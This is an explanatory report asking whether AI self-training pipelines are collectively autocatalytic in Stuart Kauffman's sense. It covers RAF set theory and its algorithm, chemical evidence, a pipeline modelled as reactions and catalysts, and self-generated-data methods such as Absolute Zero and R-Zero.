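# Are the self-training loops of AI systems collectively autocatalytic?

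## Autocatalytic sets and the test for them

A self-training loop is a process in which AI models help produce the data, code, checks or decisions that go into later models. Developers of large AI systems now run such loops routinely. For example, a model may write practice problems for its successor, grade the answers, and draft part of the successor's training software. In 1971 Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, proposed that a group of molecules could reproduce as a whole, with no member copying itself, if the members sped up one another's formation from simpler materials around them. He called such a group collectively autocatalytic. The theory that grew out of his idea has a precise test for whether the self-training loops of AI systems are collectively autocatalytic in the same sense.

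The AI models are mostly language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a training program runs through trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers as well as answers scored by people, other models or automatic checks. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that can follow instructions or write software. Both stages consume compute, the processing work of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model doesn't change its weights, so a single model can write a million training examples without being used up, which is why it invites comparison with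 a catalyst.

### Kauffman's proposal

*Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions* (Hordijk and Steel, 2016) defines a catalyst as a molecule type that significantly speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Catalysts speed up almost all the organic reactions in living things. Autocatalysis is the special case in which a reaction's product catalyses that same reaction, so the product forms faster as it accumulates.

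*Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* (Kauffman, 2011) describes the worry about the origin of life that led Kauffman to the idea. Most researchers at the time looked to template copying, in which a strand of RNA or DNA lines up complementary building blocks, which then join into a second strand. The chemist Leslie Orgel and others tried for about 40 years to make RNA copy itself this way without enzymes, and by 2011 nobody had succeeded. Kauffman had a more philosophical doubt, which was whether life would have been impossible if the constants of physics had been different and chemistry had ruled out the double helix. Not wanting that to be true, Kauffman looked for a form of molecular reproduction that did not need templates.

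The simplest case has two molecules, A and B. A catalyses the formation of B from B's precursors, and B catalyses the formation of A from A's precursors. Neither catalyses its own formation, but together they catalyse the formation of both. Kauffman points out that a living cell works the same way, since no molecule in it catalyses its own formation.

Kauffman used a counting argument to explain why such sets should turn up by chance. His model contains polymers, or chain molecules, built from two kinds of unit, and the only reactions are joining two chains or cutting one. Every chain has the same small probability of catalysing any given reaction. If chains can be at most *n* units long, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 types of chain and (*n* − 2)2ⁿ⁺¹ + 4 reactions, counting a join and the matching cut as one. With a maximum length of five units, there are 62 types and 196 reactions, or about three reactions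 per type. At 13 units, there are 16,382 types and 180,228 reactions, or about eleven per type. The number of reactions grows faster than the number of types, and each reaction is another chance for some molecule to act as a catalyst. Each molecule therefore catalyses more reactions on average, even though the probability of catalysis stays fixed.

Kauffman illustrates the explosion with numbers. With two peptides (short protein chains) and one candidate catalyst, almost certainly nothing happens. But ten thousand peptides can join in pairs in 100 million ways. If there are ten million candidate catalysts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catalysing any particular join, about a million joins should be catalysed. The million products can pair up in a trillion ways, so the next round should yield about ten billion products.

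Kauffman used a result about random graphs from Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi to explain how many catalysed reactions could form a self-sustaining set. When lines are added at random between dots, a single cluster abruptly takes in a large share of the dots once there are more than half as many lines as dots. Catalysed reactions should link up in the same way once molecular diversity passes a critical point. Kauffman's *Autocatalytic sets of proteins* (1986) therefore treats the emergence of such sets as close to inevitable in any sufficiently complex collection of proteins. Farmer, Kauffman and Packard judged in *Autocatalytic Replication of Polymers* (1986) that the critical diversity was not very large.

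The borrowed theorem does not strictly apply, as Kauffman partly acknowledged. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2019) gives five reasons, including that the theorem concerns lines without direction, whereas catalysis runs one way, and that a giant cluster of reactions might have no route back to the simple molecules in the surroundings. Another objection is chemical. Assigning catalysts purely at random can require a chain of two units to recognise two particular long chains but ignore others with identical ends, which no real molecule could do. *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (Hordijk, Wills and Steel, 2013) addresses this by requiring a catalyst to carry a sequence that matches the site it acts on, or by letting only the longest chains catalyse anything. Autocatalytic sets still formed, and several of their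 properties followed closely from the simple random model, so the conclusion held up better than the original argument for it.

### The formal definition

Mike Steel, a mathematician, and Wim Hordijk, a computer scientist, turned Kauffman's idea into a definition that a computer can check. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, starts from a reaction system with four parts:

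- *X*, a set of molecule types
- *R*, a set of reactions, each of which turns some types (its reactants) into others (its products)
- *C*, a list of catalysis assignments, where the pair (*x*, *r*) means that molecule type *x* can catalyse reaction *r*
- *F*, the food set, the types that the environment supplies

Let *R′* be a subset of the reactions. The closure of the food set under *R′*, written *W*, is everything that can be built from the food with those reactions. We find it by starting with the food, adding the products of every reaction in *R′* whose reactants are already present, and repeating until nothing new appears. We ignore catalysts in this calculation.

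The selection *R′* is a reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or RAF set, if it contains at least one reaction and every reaction *r* in it meets two conditions:

1. Reflexively autocatalytic: some molecule type *x* in *W* can catalyse *r*.
2. Food-generated: every reactant of *r* is in *W*.

The reflexively autocatalytic condition is also known as catalytic closure. Both conditions refer to *W*, and they allow circular catalysis, in which A helps to make B while B helps to make A. They don't allow a set whose reactions can't start without each other's products. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) shows three reactions in which every reactant is either food or the product of another of the three. Each reaction needs a product of another before it can happen, so *W* never grows beyond the food and the set fails. The conditions treat catalysts and reactants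 differently because a reaction can still happen slowly without its catalyst, but can't happen without a reactant.

The definition depends on which types of items are available but not on their quantities, unlike a rival stoichiometric definition of autocatalysis. The items also don't have to be molecules. Steel and Hordijk (2018) observe in *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks* that a reaction can be any process that transforms items into new items with the help of items that it does not use up.

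### Finding the maximal RAF

The union of two RAF sets is also an RAF set. A network that contains any RAF set therefore contains a single largest one, the maximal RAF, which an algorithm can find by removing the reactions that cannot belong to it.

An invented example is a network of five reactions among chains of the units a and b. Its food set consists of the single units a and b.

| Reaction | What it does | Catalyst |
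|---|---|---|
| r1 | a + b → ab | ba |
| r2 | b + a → ba | ab |
| r3 | ab + a → aba | b |
| r4 | ba + b → bab | aba |
| r5 | bab + a → baba | bbb |

The algorithm begins with all five reactions and works out the closure of the food set. At the start *W* holds only a and b, which are enough for r1 and r2 to add ab and ba. Those products let r3 add aba and r4 add bab, and then r5 adds baba. Another sweep adds nothing, so *W* holds seven types: a, b, ab, ba, aba, bab and baba.

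The algorithm then checks each reaction against *W*. Every reaction has its reactants in *W*, and reactions r1 to r4 also have their catalysts there. The catalyst of r5, bbb, is not in the food and no reaction makes it, so the algorithm deletes r5.

After each deletion the algorithm recomputes *W*, because the deleted reaction may have been the only source of some molecule. Here *W* loses baba. None of the remaining reactions uses baba as a reactant or catalyst, so r1 to r4 all pass again, and together they are the maximal RAF.

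Deletions can also cascade. In the six-reaction example that Hordijk uses, the procedure deletes r6 first because it has no catalyst. But r6 was the only source of p6, and p6 was the only catalyst for r5, so the procedure deletes r5 too. If the cascade removes every reaction, the network contains no RAF set. The procedure is fast enough that researchers have run it on random networks of several million reactions. Its worst-case running time grows as the number of molecule types multiplied by the cube of the number of reactions.

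The result of the test depends heavily on the food set. Adding bbb to the small network's food set allows r5 to survive, even though the five reactions are the same.

### Food as catalyst, irreducible sets and the problem of starting

In the small network, the food item b catalyses r3. Under the original definition, a food item counted as a catalyst only if some reaction in the set also consumed or produced it. Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011) relaxed this rule in *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, so that anything in the closure of the food set now counts. The change makes the definition simpler, but it also means that a single reaction whose reactants and catalyst all come from the food set is a RAF set by itself, even though nothing in it helps to produce anything else in it. Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues (2015) call such cases trivial in *Autocatalytic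 sets in E. coli metabolism*.

A maximal RAF may also contain reactions that the rest of the set does not need. In the example, r3 and r4 depend on r1 and r2, but r1 and r2 form a RAF set without them. That pair is an irreducible RAF because removing either reaction leaves no RAF set. One can find an irreducible RAF by removing reactions one at a time, rerunning the algorithm after each removal, and restoring any reaction whose removal leaves no RAF set. Finding the smallest RAF set in a network is far harder. Steel and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. A network can also contain exponentially many irreducible RAFs.

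The pair r1 and r2 passes the test, but from food alone neither reaction can run with its catalyst present, because r1 needs ba and r2 needs ab. A constructively autocatalytic set, or CAF, is a RAF set whose reactions can be ordered so that each reaction's reactants and at least one of its catalysts are already available, either from the food or from earlier reactions. The small network contains no CAF. It could still start in a test tube, because a and b would sooner or later join without a catalyst. The first ab would then speed up r2, and from then on every reaction would have its catalyst. Hordijk and Steel describe this delay as a waiting time, after which the set can in principle grow exponentially.

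A seed would have the same effect. If a chemist adds ab to the food, r2 runs and makes ba, which catalyzes r1. Then r3 runs, followed by r4. All four reactions now form a constructively autocatalytic set.

### How much catalysis a random network needs

Kauffman's original argument required the average number of reactions that each molecule catalyses to grow exponentially with the maximum chain length *n*, which is chemically implausible. Hordijk and Steel first found in simulations that far less catalysis was enough, and Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, showed that linear growth in *n* is both necessary and sufficient.

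The reason is a pleasing bit of counting. Suppose each molecule catalyses on average at least λ*n* reactions. Then each joining reaction has on average at least λ catalysts, and the chance that it has none is at most *e*^(−λ). A chain of *s* units can arise from *s* − 1 different final joins, so the chance that all of them lack a catalyst is at most *e*^(−λ(*s*−1)). Long chains are numerous, but each has many routes to it, and for large enough λ the routes win. Adding up over all chains longer than the longest food item, of length *t*, and writing κ for the number of kinds of unit, gives

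probability of a RAF set ≥ 1 − κ(κ*e*^(−λ))^*t* / (1 − κ*e*^(−λ)).

With two kinds of unit and food of up to two units, the probability is at least about 0.80 when λ = 2 and 0.997 when λ = 4, however long the chains. Hordijk, Wills and Steel report that less catalysis was enough in simulations, where between one and two catalysed reactions per molecule sufficed for maximum lengths up to at least 50.

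The exponential requirement does hold for constructively autocatalytic sets. A self-sustaining set can therefore form far more easily if a few reactions are allowed to happen once without a catalyst.

Hordijk and colleagues estimate that a random peptide has about a one in 100,000 chance of catalysing a random reaction. They infer this from experiments that expose millions of random peptides to a target and count how many bind, and from the finding that antibodies that bind a stable imitation of a reaction's halfway state mostly catalyse the reaction too. The figure is rough, and the estimates behind it differ by a factor of a hundred. At that rate, RAF sets become very likely once chains reach 13 units, when there are around 16,000 types of polymer, each catalysing about 1.8 reactions on average. RNA looks much less promising, since a search through more than 10¹⁵ random sequences found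 only 65 that catalysed the desired reaction.

The sets that appear at this threshold are large. The maximal RAF contains about 14,000 polymer types on average, and even an irreducible RAF has just over 4,000. If every product instead forms directly from food in a single step, the food-generated condition holds automatically, and any closed ring of catalysis is a RAF set. These sets need more variety to appear, up to about 50,000 types at the same rate of catalysis, but they have only about four members.

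These figures all assume that catalytic ability is spread evenly across molecules, which need not be true. At the opposite extreme, each molecule catalyses either every reaction or none. One universal catalyst is then enough, so the chance of a RAF set is the chance that at least one such molecule exists. Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, give the most general treatment so far. They assign each molecule a random weight for its catalytic activity and let its compatibility vary from reaction to reaction. When the weights are so unequal that their average is infinite, the probability of a RAF set can approach one even while the overall intensity of catalysis falls towards zero. A few very active molecules catalyse the whole network, and in some cases a single one is sufficient. This case may be relevant to AI, because developers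 can use one general-purpose model at many different steps.

### Evidence from real chemistry

Chemists have built small autocatalytic sets. In the early 1990s, by Kauffman's account, Günter von Kiedrowski made a strand of six DNA units that joined two three-unit fragments into another copy of itself, and soon afterwards a pair of six-unit strands that each assembled the other. Reza Ghadiri did the same with proteins, making a peptide of 32 amino acids that joined two fragments, of 15 and 17 amino acids, into a new copy of itself. A pair of peptides that catalysed each other's formation came next, and later a set of nine.

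The largest laboratory sets are made of RNA. Gerald Joyce's group made pairs of ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as catalysts) in which each member assembles the other. The review *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* describes how Lincoln and Joyce then ran 12 such pairs together on 48 supplied substrates. Niles Lehman's group worked with a ribozyme of around 200 units from the bacterium *Azoarcus*. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* reports that they cut it in two at three different places, giving three pairs of fragments. They also altered the recognition sequences so that each assembled ribozyme did little to assemble more of itself and instead helped to assemble another. Larger versions included up to 16 ribozymes.

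The review article *Hypercycle* describes an experiment in which Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues compared "selfish" ribozymes, which assemble only themselves, with cooperative ones, which assemble one another. The selfish ribozymes grew faster on their own. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, the cooperative network outgrew the selfish ribozymes and drew them into its reactions. A set can therefore have an advantage that none of its members would have alone.

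The experiments leave Kauffman's larger claim open because the chemists designed the catalysts and supplied fragments that were one or a few joins short of the finished product. Nobody has yet watched an autocatalytic set emerge unplanned from a sufficiently varied mixture, and Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, list that as an experiment still to be done. They also report that computer analysis has found autocatalytic sets of small molecules, with no DNA, RNA or protein, in all 6,700 prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) in one survey. The sets range from a few dozen to a few hundred molecule types. Kauffman and Roli note that nobody has shown these sets reproducing in a test tube.

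Sousa and colleagues modelled the metabolism of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* as a network of 1,826 reactions among 1,199 molecule types and ran the algorithm on it. The maximal RAF contained 1,787 of the reactions, or 98 per cent. Only 42 of the molecule types acted as catalysts, which is the kind of unevenness that Kim and Sönmez study.

That 98 per cent depends on what Sousa and colleagues counted as food. They put 438 items in the food set, including nutrients, metals, ATP (the cell's energy carrier) and several placeholder catalysts. One placeholder, labelled "Protein", stood in for every enzyme with no known cofactor, a non-protein helper that could otherwise serve as the catalyst in the model. "Protein" catalyses 582 reactions, and without it the maximal RAF loses 1,644 of its 1,787 reactions. A living cell makes its own proteins, but Sousa and colleagues assumed that these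 came from outside. The result also depends on trivial reactions, which have both their reactants and a catalyst in the food set. When the food set was cut to the 123 items needed to keep the maximal RAF whole, 63 reactions were trivial in this sense, and removing them left a RAF set of only 17 reactions.

The smaller food set also brings back the problem of how the reactions start. With the full food set, which includes ATP, all 1,787 reactions can start in sequence with their catalysts already available, but with the 123 items only 434 can. The other 1,353 cannot start until at least some reactions have happened once without a catalyst. A real bacterium avoids this problem because it inherits working catalysts from its parent cell.

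## A training pipeline written as reactions and catalysts

The four lists that define a reaction system (items, reactions, catalysts and food) need not describe chemistry. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (Hordijk and Steel, 2012) restates the algorithm for any collection whose members each have a requirement. The algorithm repeatedly deletes members whose requirements exceed what the collection can offer. If adding members never reduces what the collection offers, this finds the single largest self-supporting group. In the paper's toy economy, the members are people who trade, and a group is viable if each person can afford to buy every good they need from someone else in the group. The same procedure solves HORN-SAT, a logic problem into which every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated.

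A computer can therefore run the algorithm on an AI training pipeline as easily as on a metabolism. The hard part is writing lists that describe the pipeline accurately.

### Goods and ideas in place of molecules

Researchers have already written such lists for economies and for human minds. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012) suggested the economic version, explicitly as speculation, and *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022) simulated it. The main work on minds is by Steel and the psychologist Liane Gabora, beginning with *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (Gabora and Steel, 2017).

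| | Economy | Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Types of goods | Memories, concepts and ideas |
| Reactions | Making a good from other goods | Learning and reflection |
| Catalysts | Goods such as hammers, conveyor belts and computers | External stimuli, or other ideas |
| Food set | The initial goods | Innate knowledge and external stimuli |

The simulated economy starts with ten goods. New goods arise from random combinations of up to four existing ones, and every good has the same small probability of helping to produce any other. When each good helped to produce five or six others on average, about half the runs contained an RAF set by the time they passed 1,000 goods. In the polymer model, an average of one or two was enough. Hordijk and Kauffman attribute the difference to the number of recipes, since a long chain can form by many different joins but each good in this economy has only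 one recipe. When an RAF set did appear, it usually included most of the economy. When they removed the recipes from one run one at a time, most removals made little difference, but a few destroyed nearly the whole set.

The paper concludes that its results strongly support seeing the economy as an autocatalytic set. That seems too strong, because the program assigned the catalysts at random and used no data from a real economy. The simulation does show that RAF sets are likely in an economy with enough goods that help to make other goods.

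Gabora and Steel wanted to explain how early humans became capable of culture that builds on itself. In their model, a reaction is a step from one thought to another, and the catalyst is whatever prompts the step. For example, you are thinking about a dog and wonder what your mother would make of it. Your idea of her view is the catalyst, and your new opinion of the dog is the product. They propose that only external stimuli could prompt such steps in earlier hominins, and that larger brains then stored memories in more detail, so memories could prompt one another and form trains of thought.

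*Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution* (Gabora and Steel, 2020) applied the model to the Acheulean hand axe, a stone tool that appeared about 1.76 million years ago. The idea of striking a stone leads to the idea of edging it, and the catalyst is the need for a sharper rim. Edging leads to thinning and thinning to shaping, each with its own need as catalyst, and a fourth reaction combines all three into the idea of how to make a hand axe. Two toolmakers take turns, each learning the other's latest idea and adding the next. The idea of edging is a product for the toolmaker who invents it, but it enters the food set of the one who learns it. Training examples written by another company's AI model are likewise food for the developer who buys them, but they become products if the analyst draws the boundary around both companies.

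In both papers, a mind necessarily contains an RAF set, because every thought that has occurred was prompted by either a stimulus, which counts as food, or an earlier thought. The more informative result is that trains of thought stay short and rare when thoughts prompt one another below a critical rate, and become frequent, persistent and complex above it. Gabora and Steel therefore call the hand-axe maker's RAF set transient, and they tentatively attribute the million years of cultural stasis that followed to a low rate. A log of everything an AI developer did to train its models would also pass the RAF test automatically, if the food set included the people who did the early work. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024) lists later uses of RAF networks, including models of cognitive development and of teams.

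### Seven reactions

The pipeline below was invented for this report and simplifies common practice. Its food set consists of human text, seed problems (a starting collection of exercises), compute, people, and an execution checker, which is a program that runs code and reports whether the result is correct.

| Reaction | Reactants | Product | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human text, compute | Research plan | People |
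| 2 | Human text, compute | Training software | People or a model |
| 3 | Human text, research plan, compute | Model | Training software |
| 4 | Seed problems, compute | Raw data | A model |
| 5 | Raw data, compute | Judge | Training software |
| 6 | Raw data, compute | Checked data | Judge or execution checker |
| 7 | Human text, checked data, research plan, compute | Model | Training software |

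Reaction 3 trains a model on human text alone. In reaction 4 a model writes practice problems and answers, and in reaction 6 a verifier discards the bad ones. The verifier is either the execution checker or a judge, a model trained to score answers. Reaction 7 then trains a model on human text and the checked data.

Most of these steps are established research topics. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, including work on models that train on data they generated, judges and other verifiers that score such data, and systems that carry out AI research. The survey describes choosing research directions as the bottleneck that keeps humans in the loop, which is why people are the only catalyst listed for reaction 1.

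The table contains two loops. In the first, a model helps write training software (reaction 2), and the software helps make a model (reactions 3 and 7). This is Kauffman's simplest case, with the model as A and the software as B. In the second, a model writes raw data, a verifier filters them, and the checked data become an ingredient of a model.

In a real pipeline, a developer would normally build the judge from an existing model and human ratings, and people are involved to some degree in almost every row.

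### How well the translation fits

Comparisons between AI and the origin of life can be too vague to be proved wrong. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) places autocatalytic chemistry and machine learning in a single story that starts with the Big Bang. It offers a perspective and proposes no new quantitative model of any of the systems it describes. The translation in the table is more than a metaphor in the sense that its entries are easier to prove wrong. If no model could write training software, we would have to delete "or a model" from reaction 2, and the first loop would disappear.

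A formal encoding can still mislead. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever a set of reactions can build all its reactants from food, infinitely many choices of catalysts turn it into an RAF set. An analyst can therefore always find catalysts that make such a pipeline qualify, so the catalyst column has to rest on evidence about how developers train models.

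The first mismatch with chemistry is that most of the reactants in the table are not used up. A collection of text can train any number of models, so it survives its use just as a catalyst does, and only compute is really consumed. We therefore need another way to tell reactants from catalysts. A reasonable one is that a reactant supplies the content of the product, while a catalyst carries out the conversion. Gabora and Steel faced a similar problem, because thinking about a rock that dents a piece of wood can change one's idea of both, and they generally treat the thought at the focus of attention as the reactant.

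The distinction between reactants and catalysts is less clear in reaction 4, where some of the information in the model passes into the data. This has little effect on the result, because the algorithm treats reactants and catalysts differently only when it computes what the reactions can build from food. Counting data as reactants is the stricter choice. Counting the model as a reactant in reaction 4 would make no difference, since reaction 3 can produce a model without any raw data.

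A deeper mismatch is that a chemical reaction can usually happen slowly without its catalyst, but training software does not write itself, and no training run happens without it. So a pipeline that passes the test could keep going once it had a working model and software, but it might have no way to start. People wrote the first training software, and later pipelines reused what they needed from earlier ones.

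A reaction's catalysts can also be alternatives, any one of which is enough, or partners, which must work together. Golnik and colleagues give industrial examples of both: platinum, palladium or nickel can each turn ethene into ethane, whereas the Hoechst-Wacker process for making acetaldehyde needs palladium and copper together. The basic RAF definition covers only alternatives, but much AI work needs partners, as when a person specifies and reviews a program that a model writes. An extra reaction can represent this by combining people and a model into a fictitious item, "supervised programmer", which then catalyses reaction 2. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) avoids the fictitious item by letting a group of items count as one catalyst. This is useful in biochemistry, where 1,052 of the 5,994 reactions in one data set involved catalysts that work only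 in combination.

The choice matters a lot in reaction 2. If the catalyst is "people or a model", a model can write the software alone. If it is "people and a model", the first loop still exists but can't run without people.

Finally, the standard algorithm is valid only if extra items never do harm, but bad training data can spoil a model. Hordijk and Steel extended the algorithm to cover inhibitors, items that block a reaction. A network with inhibitors may have several maximal sets instead of one, and finding any of them is NP-complete in general, though practical when there are few kinds of inhibition. The seven reactions avoid this complication by letting only checked data into reaction 7, which works only if the verifier catches the harmful examples.

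### When the successor is a different model

A chemical loop makes more of the same molecules. Hordijk and Steel simulated two reactions that catalysed each other alongside two uncatalysed reactions with the same basic rate. The products of the catalysed reactions grew exponentially, because every new molecule was another catalyst of the same kind, while the products of the uncatalysed reactions grew linearly. An AI developer can make more of the same model by copying a file, but training produces a different model, with different weights and usually different abilities. It is therefore unclear whether the training loop ever returns to its starting point.

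Suppose a model, M1, writes the software and data that a developer uses to train M2, and M2 does the same for M3. If we count every model as a separate type, the models form a chain rather than a cycle, because no model helps to make an earlier one.

The chain can still be an RAF set. If people are in the food set, they can write the software for M1, and each later step then uses only food and things that earlier steps have made. This makes the chain a constructively autocatalytic set, like the record of a person's thoughts. But no item in it helps to make anything that in turn helps to make that item, so the chain is not collectively autocatalytic in Kauffman's sense. It also depends entirely on its first catalyst, because removing people removes M1, which removes M2, and so on to the end of the chain. Golnik and colleagues cite a theorem that an RAF set that is not entirely a constructively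 autocatalytic set always meets the stricter stoichiometric definition of autocatalysis as well. The chain is entirely constructively autocatalytic, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it meets the stricter definition.

There is a good case for counting models one by one, because a developer trains M1 once, uses it for a while and retires it. Nobody routinely uses a new model to train the old one again. In the economic model, every new good is also a new type, but recipes can be used repeatedly, so a later good can help make more of an earlier one, as a computer can help run a hammer factory.

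Grouping M1 and M2 together as "a model" also assumes that M2 can do the jobs M1 did, which is the point in dispute. If M2 has lost some of the necessary ability by training on M1's output, the loop is failing but the label stays the same. There is also no standard measure of what persists as a system changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification cannot record when improvements to outputs, an evaluator and a research method are all part of one system's development, and they know of no measurement that would show this.

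However, every encoding groups things that differ. The label "human text" covers collections that change from month to month, just as "Protein" covered many enzymes in the *E. coli* network. Golnik and colleagues show that even a reaction in RAF theory is a group, made up of all the chemical reactions that differ only in their catalysts. If two things had to be identical to share a label, a bacterium would not count as reproducing either, because a daughter cell is never an exact copy of its parent.

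Gabora and Steel faced the same problem with ideas. They treat the idea of edging in two toolmakers' minds as two separate items, but call the items homologous because both concern the same feature of the world. This lets them say that an idea has spread through a group. Their approach is only a partial precedent for grouping models, because it links the two ideas without merging them into one type.

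The loop may also close with M1 and M2 kept separate, because the definition concerns what an item can catalyse, whether or not it has ever done so. M2 could write the software for a repeat of M1's training run. If that software counts as the same type whoever writes it, then M2 helps to make the software, the software helps to make M1, and M1 helps to make M2. Developers have little reason to do this, and the loop arguably exists only on paper, but so far the same is true of the autocatalytic sets found in bacterial metabolism.

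Grouping is the better reading for testing whether a pipeline can keep itself going, as long as the label "model" stands for specific abilities. Any model with that label must be able to write working training software and generate usable raw data, because reactions 2 and 4 depend on those abilities. Reactions 3 and 7 must therefore both produce models that have them. This restricts reaction 3, since the language models of 2019, which were trained on human text, could not write working training software.

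If the model made by reaction 3 can't write the software, we can use two labels for models instead of one. Reaction 3 then makes a basic model, which can generate raw data, and only reaction 7 makes a capable model, which can also write the software. The first loop still closes, because a capable model can write the software that trains another capable model, but the loop now needs checked data and therefore a verifier.

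Even a careful grouping ignores improvement. If M2 is far better than M1, both still count as "a model" and the network is the same. A closed loop of this kind means that the pipeline can keep replacing its models with others that do the same jobs, whether or not the replacements are better.

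## Models that produce training data

Researchers have run the data-writing part of the seven-reaction pipeline (reactions 4, 6 and 7) many times, mostly on small models with public weights. Their results show how much of this work a model can do and how many rounds pass before the model stops improving.

Each round has three steps:

1. Generate. The model writes outputs, such as ten answers to each of several thousand problems.
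2. Filter. A verifier scores the outputs, and software discards the bad ones.
3. Train. A training program adjusts the weights to make the surviving outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, which most recent systems use, the program works directly from the scores, making high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The updated model then writes the next batch.

The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives several reasons why a model can learn from its own output. One is selection, since picking the best of 1,024 outputs can add as much as ten bits of information that a typical output doesn't have. Another is computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, but finding it can take an enormous search. A model trained on the results of such searches learns to play well without searching. In the same way, a model that solves a problem once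 in 50 attempts can train on the one success and then need fewer attempts at similar problems.

Some theorists call this process sharpening, because training shifts probability towards good outputs the model could already produce but rarely did. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, covers this theory and also reports that repeatedly pretraining a model on its own text, without special selection, did not improve any model larger than toy size. The gains that other researchers had reported depended on prompts and filters designed by people.

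### Early systems

Each of the early systems had the model produce a different part of its training data. In Self-Instruct (2022), people write a few example instructions and the model writes many more. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPICE* that this collection is fixed, so it doesn't get harder as the model improves.

STaR (2022) starts with problems whose answers are known. The model writes out its reasoning, and the software keeps only the reasoning that reaches the right answer. This filter also keeps wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), the model both writes responses and judges them, so training can improve both skills. Chen and colleagues call this method the first widely noticed example of a genuinely recursive training loop.

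These systems still needed people to supply at least some of the questions or instructions. *LongZero* (2026) describes later systems in which the model proposes its own tasks and learns by solving them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero are the best-known examples.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to set programming tasks and to solve them. Each task is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. Hiding one of the three parts produces one of three types of task:

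- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program return the given output.
- Induction: write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

For the first two types, the model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a program and input that differ from them. The software then runs the program in Python and rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description. When it later tries to solve the task, it sees the description and half of the input-output examples, and must write a program that works on the other half.

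The model receives a reward of 1 for each correct solution. Its reward for setting a task is 1 minus the average success rate, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task solved in one attempt out of four therefore gives a reward of 0.75. The training program uses both rewards to update the same set of weights.

The main experiments started from seven-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models made by Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

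The code-specialised version's average score across programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-curated examples. The code version's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

The gains depended on the starting model. Code-specialised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2. Training was continuous, with no separate rounds. On tasks similar to the training tasks, the smallest Qwen model levelled off, but the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

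### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) also does without the code executor. It starts with two copies of a base model (a model that has only been pretrained). One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

In the first half of a round, the training program updates only the Challenger. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and the software finds the most common answer. If *p* is the share of the ten answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

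1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question that splits the Solver five to five earns the full reward of 1 before the penalty, while one on which nine answers agree earns 0.2.

In the second half, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver again answers each ten times. The software keeps the questions whose most common answer appears between three and seven times and treats that answer as correct. The Solver then trains on those questions and receives a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

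Nothing in this loop checks whether the majority is right. If the Solver makes the same mistake in six answers out of ten, the question stays in the training set with a wrong label, and training makes the mistake more likely.

Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 over four rounds. The figures are average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
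|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the smallest model peaked. The largest peaked in the third round. After four rounds, all three were still better than their starting models.

Meanwhile the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Agreement fell from 79 per cent to 69 and then to 63. The questions had also become harder. The Solver from the first round scored 59 per cent on the first set and 47 per cent on the third. The Challenger's reward encouraged harder questions, which made the majority vote less reliable.

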